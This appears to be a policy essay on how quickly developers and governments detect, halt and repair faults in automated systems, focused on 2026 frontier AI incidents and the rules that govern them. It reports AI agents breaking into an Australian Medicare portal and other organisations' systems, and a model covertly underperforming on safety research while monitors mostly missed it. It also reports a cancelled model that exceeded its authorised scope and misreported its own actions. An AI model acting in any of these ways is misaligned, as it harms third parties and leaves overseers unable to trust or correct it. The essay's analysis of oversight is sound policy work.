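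OpenAI was in the best position to prevent the breach, since it ran the agent and decided what the agent could reach. By late September it had blocked live internet access in these research environments and was giving agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also said that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff immediately. If so, OpenAI could have stopped the agent with measures that it introduced within about three months. But this is the company's own judgement, and it is easier to build a monitor that would detect a known incident than one that will detect new kinds of incident.

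Services Australia could have prevented this breach by securing its server. The health institute's defences kept the agent away from non-public data. But nobody in Australia could switch the agent off, and Services Australia apparently didn't know it had been there.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

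OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the server on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

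The email had offered a briefing, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian, Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Both sides were slow, although OpenAI's delay was much longer and began when only OpenAI knew about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened.

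OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the government a full account. It has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings. A company might reasonably wait for the full facts before making a public statement, but it has much less reason to wait before warning the owner of an insecure server. By 12 August OpenAI had a record of a way into the portal that someone malicious might also find. The documents show Services Australia working to secure its systems on 14 September, 33 days later. A two-line warning in August would have been enough to start that work.

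OpenAI also decided for itself which incidents to report. Smalley and Greig write that the breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI judged that the agent's activity at the health institute "seemed consistent with public access" and did not meet its criterion for disclosure. That may accurately describe the data the agent obtained, but the agent had been trying to get non-public data. An organisation would probably like to know about such an attempt even if it failed.

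OpenAI apologised for the breaches on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers eight days later, and OpenAI conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. A government taskforce is examining whether anyone broke Australian law and whether the law is adequate. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that the inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

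New legislation in 2027 may require AI companies to report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Albanese, in *Press conference*, had announced plans for national AI laws before the breach became public, but the breach gave the government a domestic example to cite.

### Detection, halt, notice and repair

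| | GPT-4o update | Medicare portal breach |
|---|---|---|
| First harm or intrusion | 24 April 2025 | 19 June 2026 |
| Developer detects it | 27 April (3 days) | by 12 August (54 days) |
| Halt | about 29 April (5 days) | agent's access apparently ended the same morning; OpenAI restricted similar agents by late September |
| Notice | 29 April (5 days) | agency: 10 September (83 days); public: 24 September (97 days) |
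| Repair | old version restored about 29 April; no remedy for users who had acted on bad advice | agency securing its systems by 14 September (87 days) |

In the GPT-4o case, as in Robodebt, a faster halt meant less harm. But the Medicare breach, which took place between about 4 and 5 a.m., was over before anyone at OpenAI noticed it. To interrupt an agent like this, a monitor has to raise an alert within minutes and someone has to respond almost immediately. Slower detection can still prevent the next breach and help the victim recover, but only if the developer acts on what it finds and tells the victim.

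Robodebt recipients got a letter, but an organisation may see nothing unusual when an AI agent breaks into its computers. The developer, whose logs record what the agent did, then has to volunteer information that embarrasses it. OpenAI did not confirm the Hugging Face attack until five days after Hugging Face had made it public.

OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

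Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which is a narrower claim than denying that any executives had. The company sent its email to Services Australia within a week of acknowledging the wiki episode. The timing may be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if outside exposure was speeding up disclosure.

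Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such incidents. According to Smalley and Greig, the company revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it has not named.

### Faults that monitors miss

In the Medicare case, people found clear evidence in OpenAI's logs once they looked, but some faults leave much less to find. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and the company's monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as AI capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research.

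A single poor result looks like a genuine failure, since the model failed most of these items either way. Researchers found the difference only by giving it the same kind of work under two descriptions and comparing the scores. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions may have nothing to flag when a model gets less done. OpenAI could have rolled the model back at any time, but first someone had to know there was a reason to.

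### Models stopped before release

Several of the best-known interventions of 2026 kept models from reaching the public. In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reports that the company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, these concerned whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

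In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had used evaluations of deception more to track progress than to block launches directly. Sixteen months later, it cancelled a major launch, Astra 6.1, largely because of such results. This is some evidence that the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o rollback influenced its decisions, though the reason may instead have been heavy public pressure after a summer of incidents. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision and for recently pausing the development of other models, but objects to a private company making the decision alone.

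Cancelling a launch is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model, because no customer has built anything on an unreleased model. The cancellation also left OpenAI's customers with GPT-6 Astra, which underperformed on safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no such underperformance, but going back to it would have meant giving up the newer model's abilities.

A limited release falls between cancelling a model and releasing it to everyone. With fewer customers, a developer can contact each of them about a fault and help them switch to an alternative. According to press reports collected in OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), the US government authorised Anthropic in June to release its Mythos model to some American companies, and President Trump asked OpenAI to delay releases over security concerns.

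None of these measures necessarily restricts what a developer does with a model in-house. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so delaying a public launch would not by itself have prevented the breach.

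## What laws and developers require before a frontier system is released

OpenAI decided for itself whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. A growing number of government rules cover releases like this and automated decisions by public agencies. How much a rule would shorten a correction lag depends on whether it requires that errors be detectable, that someone be able to halt the system, that people harmed by it get redress, and that someone show before release that these arrangements work. A rule may instead require only a document describing the arrangements.

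### Rules for decisions about people

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI according to its use. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes deciding whether to grant, cut or reclaim public benefits, and evaluating what students have learned. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can spot malfunctions, overrule an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires an agency that uses one to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Australian officers who processed the 964 unlawful cancellations had no way to decide against cancelling, and a high-risk system that left its overseers in that position would probably breach both articles.

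Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall it. An agency with reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend its use and tell the regulator. Robodebt's managers carried on despite good reasons to stop, so these duties are worth much more if someone else can enforce them. National regulators can order a system off the market.

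Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people who are seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to have the agency explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This would have helped the Dutch parents who asked what was wrong with their claims and got no answer, but it would not have cancelled their debts. The Act also lets people complain to a regulator, but it leaves repayment and compensation to other laws, so people would still have to rely on the kinds of objections and court cases that failed those parents for years.

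Before launch, the developer must test the system and, for benefits software, certify its own compliance. Before first using the system, a public body must also assess how it could affect people's rights. The body must include in the assessment what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This is close to requiring a correction plan before deployment, but the body only has to notify the regulator of the results and doesn't need the regulator's approval.

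Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new start date for the listed uses, including benefits, is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act as adopted also gave public bodies until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

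It is unclear whether people can already demand an explanation. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were postponed. An agency could answer a request today by arguing that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

The Act's definition of AI also leaves out much ordinary automation, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The Dutch risk model learned from past cases, so it would fall under the Act. Robodebt's division by 26 and Michigan's decision rules probably would not, although each produced more wrongful decisions than the Dutch model's selections did. Australia's planned framework would avoid this problem by covering automated decisions in general, but the government has not written it yet.

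In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). They must also offer remedies or appeals to the people affected (Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*). Agencies need a plan to stop using a system that performs badly, and must stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risk.

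This memorandum comes closest to meeting all four tests on paper, but agencies largely check their own compliance. They had 365 days, until April 2026, to document it. An agency can waive a requirement but must report the waiver to OMB and publish it with a justification. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

These documents show which systems an agency admits to using and where it admits to falling short. They are weak evidence that its safeguards work, because an inventory doesn't show how often staff overrule a bad output or whether anyone has tested the shutdown plan. Agencies can also influence whether the memorandum applies to a system. Dutch caseworkers made their own decisions after seeing a case, so their department could have argued that the risk score was not a principal basis for cutting anyone's benefit.

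M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover a state system like MiDAS. OMB is mainly responsible for enforcement, and it reports to the same president as the agencies it supervises. The approach has at least survived a change of administration. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum also required risk assessments, safeguards for high-impact systems and a clear process for waivers.

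### Rules for frontier developers

Whether laws on frontier models apply depends mainly on how much computing a developer used in training, regardless of how people later use the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply.

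The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess a model's risks before putting it on the market and to go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, which may mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model. They must normally also bring in independent evaluators. They send their safety framework and a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office, but don't have to wait for its approval. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

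Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which follow the same core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when it deploys a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. By default, it must also send the state a confidential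 quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models in-house. This partly makes up for the laws' narrow definition of deployment, which excludes in-house use.

A computing threshold is simple to apply, but it can miss a very capable model that a developer trained efficiently. California anticipated this problem in SB 53, which requires the state's technology department to review the definition by January 2027 and every year after.

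The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
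| Independent audit | no | no | every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In each state, the attorney general enforces these penalties, which are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

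In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. New York has also authorized a new office in its Department of Financial Services to make further rules. The office could, for instance, require developers to publish more information after an incident.

None of the three states requires developers to be able to shut a model down. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, SB 53 has no "kill switch" requirement and no rigid testing regime. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a shutdown capability, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text of the New York State Legislature's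 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no such ban.

New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from deploying a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and people the state can contact. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

A developer's framework must describe how the developer will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If the developer promises to shut a model down in certain circumstances and then doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty. This makes previously voluntary promises legally enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

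Illinois's main addition is its audit requirement, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first among these laws. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

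An auditor could discover that a company has ignored its own framework, a failure that outsiders rarely see. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its safeguards are good enough, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework could pass. The audit is annual and not tied to a launch, so a model could be in use for months before an auditor looks at how the company handled it.

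### Which failures a developer would have to report

The reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which all three states define narrowly. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

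OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal apparently meets none of these conditions. It caused no known injuries, and the agent's target was someone else's server. If the breach had qualified and the clock had started on 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had documented it, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September. A report required by these laws would still have gone to an American state, not to the agency with the insecure server.

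The sycophantic GPT-4o update would also have been hard to catch. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial, and OpenAI thought this update too subtle to announce. The rules come closer to covering GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research, but a lawyer could argue that doing poor work is different from subverting the monitoring.

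Employees may notice problems that never qualify as incidents. California and Illinois protect staff who handle critical safety risks if they disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. New York's RAISE Act contains no such protection. California and Illinois also require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, to give whoever made a report monthly updates, and normally to share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. This would make it harder for directors and officers to remain unaware of a problem than it was for the secretary of the Robodebt department, but the rule doesn't require them to act.

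These laws do little for a person harmed by a model. Penalties go to the state, and New York and Illinois specify that their laws do not let individuals sue over violations. They leave existing rights intact, so a victim may still be able to bring an ordinary negligence claim. To win, the victim would have to find out what the model did, but incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states.

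### What developers promise

The largest developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will use if a model has them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a review of the safety case before an external launch if a model reaches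 a critical capability level. For some of the most advanced capabilities, it extends these reviews to large internal deployments.

Anthropic originally promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced much of that promise with public safety goals and regular risk reports. This shows that a voluntary commitment gives little protection when the company that made it can rewrite it. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework, but allows the developer to change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

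All three frameworks concentrate on severe risks. A model that flatters people into reckless decisions could pass every test for weapons or hacking. The frameworks also have no process for finding and compensating people after a failure.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further than American law requires by pausing the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the decision in an essay. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No specific incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest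 frontier model to address security*).

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Few commitments restrict in-house use, which is how the Medicare breach began. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover that breach, so 14 days may not be long enough to find similar problems.

The pause makes working safeguards, at least against misuse, a condition of release. It could also be expensive for a company that had gone public only 11 days earlier, which makes it more credible than a written policy. But Anthropic sets the standard, measures its own progress and decides when to resume. No regulator can make it continue the pause unless it writes the commitment into its published framework, which it could still revise.

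Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. For now, holding a model back is mostly voluntary. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

| Rule | Must errors be detectable? | Must someone be able to halt it? | Redress | Proof before release | Who enforces it |
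|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (mostly from December 2027) | yes | yes | explanation and complaint only | developer's own tests and, for benefits, self-certification | national regulators |
| M-25-21 | yes | yes, with a plan to stop | remedies or appeals | agency's own tests, with waivers | OMB |
| EU code of practice | yes, for systemic risks | yes; the Commission can also order a recall | none | risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators | European Commission, through the AI Act |
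| California SB 53 | catastrophic risks only | no | none | published summary of the developer's assessments | attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | catastrophic risks only | no | none | published summary of the developer's assessments | attorney general and a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | catastrophic risks only | no | none | published summary; yearly audit not tied to release | attorney general and the state emergency agency |
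| Developers' frameworks | mainly severe risks | at the company's discretion | none | mostly the company's own tests | the company; state attorneys general where the law requires compliance |

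## Should working oversight and rollback be a condition of deployment?

California, New York and Illinois let a developer release a frontier model without proving that it can find, stop and repair the model's mistakes. The state failures suggest an argument for requiring that proof:

1. Automated systems can harm people faster than ordinary correction channels can find and stop the errors.
2. Once a system is running, the organisation behind it often has reasons not to stop it.
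3. Money cannot undo some of the harm.
4. If organisations had to prove before launch that they could find, stop and repair errors, their systems would do less harm.
5. Frontier AI systems are similar enough to the state systems for the same to be true of them.

Therefore, developers should not deploy frontier systems at scale without this proof.

### Testing the premises

The welfare cases strongly support premise 1, about speed. Michigan's software produced hundreds of false fraud findings a week while people waited months for an appeal. Developers can halt a model much faster, but OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update probably reached many more people in five days than Robodebt did in four years.

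Premise 2, about reasons not to stop, is true of the welfare agencies, but the evidence on developers is mixed. OpenAI acted quickly on GPT-4o, when users were complaining in public, but was slow to disclose the Medicare breach, which only it knew about. Organisations seem to correct faults faster when other people can see them.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 3. Refunds did not bring back homes, marriages or lives.

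Premise 4, that proof before launch would reduce the harm, is the weakest. The department running Robodebt paused the software in 2017 and restarted it with the unlawful calculation intact, so it would have passed any test that required only an off switch. Carney notes that countries differ in how much they rely on preventive steps (such as America's open hearings on new rules), tribunals and courts, and that all three have failed against automated welfare systems. Checks before launch therefore have no special record of success.

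None of the five cases involved a launch that depended on proof that oversight and rollback worked, so they can't show directly whether requiring such proof is effective. They do suggest that an off switch is not enough unless someone who doesn't benefit from the system can insist on using the switch.

Premise 5, about similarity, is only partly true, and several of the objections below concern it.

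### What a requirement could demand

Under Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight, an off switch and a fallback are forms of control, while searching for errors and compensating people are forms of oversight. In Robodebt, tribunal members knew that income averaging was unlawful but couldn't stop it, and the officials who could ignored or concealed the problem. A requirement should therefore cover both and connect them.

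The numbers in this table are only illustrations:

| Requirement | What it could mean | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Outsiders insert errors, and the organisation's monitors must find 95% of them within a week | Routine checks on Australia's benefit cancellations assumed that the software followed the law |
| A named person who can halt the system | This person can stop it within 24 hours without anyone else's consent | Australia's employment department took ten months to stop the cancellations after its lawyers' warning |
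| A rehearsed fallback | Staff switch to the fallback before launch and work with it for a week | Most BTEC students waited more than a week for revised grades |
| Records | Staff can list everyone a particular version affected within a day | Officials had to search files by hand for Robodebt cases |
| A duty to search | After confirming one error, the organisation has 30 days to look for others like it | Rulings against Robodebt helped only the people who had appealed |
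| Funds for redress | The organisation sets money aside, or buys insurance, before launch | Michigan's victims waited more than eight years for compensation |

Planted errors test whether monitoring works, which a written description of the monitoring can't do. A monitor that catches 95% of errors has only about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A perfect score on 59 planted errors is fairly good evidence that the monitor catches more than 95% of errors like those. It is little evidence of how well the monitor catches kinds of error the testers never thought of.

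Testers could have exposed Robodebt's error with a simple test before launch, by entering the record of a man who worked for half the year and truthfully claimed benefits for the other half. The system would have demanded thousands of dollars from him. But legal advice against averaging annual income had already failed to stop the scheme, so the test result would have had to go to someone outside the department with the power to refuse the launch.

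A named person can't stop every failure in time because, as Manheim and Homewood warn, some cause harm faster than anyone can react. A 24-hour limit would have been useless against the Medicare breach, so for agents the requirement would also have to include technical limits on what they can reach.

Keeping records is harder for a chatbot developer than for a benefits agency. An agency already knows who it has sent letters to, while a developer might have to store years of private conversations, which would create a new risk. A reasonable compromise might be to keep full records when the model makes or settles a decision about someone, and to keep other records for less time.

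To score a whole arrangement, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation rates when an organisation has no better measure. Suppose monitors examine 90% of outcomes, recognise 80% of the errors they examine, and the organisation repairs half of those:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%

Examining every outcome would raise the score only to 40%, but repairing 90% of the errors found would raise it to 65%. So a developer that keeps improving its monitoring but has no process for helping people will score badly.

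An organisation would also have to repeat the tests when it changes the system or its use. In one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, a self-driving car relies on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, and someone then uses the car to transport children who cannot drive.

### Limiting the size of a release

A regulator could use the results of these tests to decide how widely a developer may release a system. Rearranging the exposure formula gives a daily limit:

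maximum outcomes per day = tolerable wrongful outcomes ÷ (error rate × days to detect and halt)

If 1,000 wrongful outcomes are tolerable, 0.1% of outcomes are wrong, and detection and halt together take 14 days, the limit is:

1,000 ÷ (0.001 × 14) ≈ 71,400 a day

A developer that could detect and halt the fault in two days would be allowed 500,000 a day. This would give companies a commercial reason to improve their correction channels, a reason the American state laws barely provide. The time to detect and halt a fault should be measured in a drill with planted errors, because a company's own estimate is likely to be optimistic.

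The error rate is harder to establish. If a developer believes that 0.1% of outcomes are wrong but the true figure is 25%, a limit of 71,400 a day would allow about 250,000 wrongful outcomes in 14 days. A regulator should therefore start with a pessimistic estimate and relax it as evidence comes in. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen outcomes and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

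If reviewers checked 300 outcomes and found no errors, that would support an error rate of 1% and a limit of about 7,100 a day. Finding none in 3,000 would support the 0.1% rate and the full 71,400. Either check works only if the reviewers can recognise an error, which Michigan's investigators often couldn't.

The same calculation gives very different results for ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had received one relevant answer a week, that would have been about 71 million answers a day, or 1,000 times the limit. To stay within 1,000 wrongful outcomes at that volume, OpenAI would have to find and stop a fault in about 20 minutes, or get only one answer in a million wrong.

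No general chatbot could meet that standard for every kind of mistake, and requiring it would be silly. A bad film recommendation doesn't matter much, while advice that leads someone to stop taking their medicine might kill them. Regulators would need separate limits for different harms, and somebody would have to decide how many of each are tolerable. The formula doesn't supply those numbers, so whoever sets the limits has to choose them openly.

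### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

California already makes permission to operate driverless cars depend on safety. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the current rules. A manufacturer must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. For light vehicles, each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

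The rules also cover what happens after launch. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of getting the message. The DMV can restrict the size of a fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives.

The mileage test is weak on its own. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study in which cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, a human would average 0.2 crashes over 50,000 miles and a Waymo 0.06, so both would probably finish the test without a crash. The test can catch a very dangerous car but can't show that a car is safer than a human driver. Much of the protection has to come from the DMV's power to act later.

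The DMV used that power in November 2026. Waymo had begun offering passengers freeway trips in California a year earlier (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Its June recall report described more than a dozen such incursions, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July.

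On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states too, to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

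The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident, without waiting for a crash. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas Robodebt's critics had to prove that the scheme was unlawful. Acting was probably easier for the DMV, which doesn't depend on Waymo's revenue, than for agencies that would have had to give up their own savings.

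But the earlier correction did not work. Nearly six months passed between the May incidents and the ban, and Waymo was again offering freeway rides for more than three of them. The pause achieved little because the fault was still there when the rides resumed, as it was when Robodebt restarted in 2017. A deployment condition should therefore apply to every restart as well as to the first launch.

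Frontier AI would be harder to regulate this way. Anyone nearby can see a car in a construction zone, and a passing driver filmed the incident with the highway patrol, but nobody outside OpenAI could see GPT-6 Astra doing worse work on safety research. The DMV could also ban the cars from freeways and still allow them on city streets. A regulator might struggle to find an equally clear boundary for a general-purpose model, though some exist, such as allowing a model to answer questions but not to act through other software.

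### Chatbots don't send debt notices

The state cases may be a poor guide to frontier AI because governments have so much power over the people they make decisions about. Centrelink could take money from someone who had no other benefits agency to turn to. A person who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to another product, and its harms are often spread thinly across many users. Carney's analysis of welfare supports this objection because he thinks remedies must reflect the imbalance of power between government and citizens.

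The best reply is that the difference affects what the condition should require more than whether to impose one. If harm is spread thinly, few people will notice or complain, so a developer needs better detection than a benefits agency does. Tracing each victim matters less when each has lost very little. Some of those harmed by an AI system also never chose to use it. Services Australia, for example, was not OpenAI's customer when an agent broke into its portal.

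The objection also fails when a government uses a frontier model to decide who gets a benefit. Such a system combines the government's power with the model's scale, so the strictest version of the condition should apply.

### Irreversible harm

Some harms are too serious to rely on correcting them afterwards. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment, for people to survive superintelligence. On this view, a rehearsed fallback is irrelevant once a system has escaped human control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants prevention, but proposes less restrictive measures. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

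This objection is correct about the harms it describes, because if even one occurrence is intolerable, no release is small enough to satisfy the formula. Manheim and Homewood also warn against treating either control or oversight as sufficient for future autonomous systems whose risks nobody has identified yet.

But it is a reason to add preventive rules while keeping the condition. A ban on models that could help build a biological weapon would not protect someone whom a permitted model flatters into a reckless decision. Amadori's focus on development does expose a serious gap in any rule that applies only after public release, as the Medicare breach showed. The condition should apply whenever a model can affect anyone outside the company, including during internal work. Manheim and Homewood's five-level scale for judging AI supervision goes further. Its highest level calls for public documentation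 of safeguards before even internal deployment.

### Faults that appear only in use

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects on society. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too deeply embedded to change. If he is right, a regulator that demands proof before launch is asking for knowledge nobody has yet.

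Developers use a similar point to argue for releasing AI gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual deployment gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case that supports this, in which a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

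This is good evidence that tests before launch miss important faults, and a good example of what the condition would require. OpenAI could learn from the failures without intolerable harm because few people were using the model, someone was watching and the company could suspend access. Collingridge similarly concluded from his dilemma that people should put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into keeping their decisions reversible and easy to correct.

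The condition requires a developer to be able to find and stop faults it failed to predict, and limits how many people use the system while it looks for them. The dispute with developers is mostly about who decides how large each step of the deployment is.

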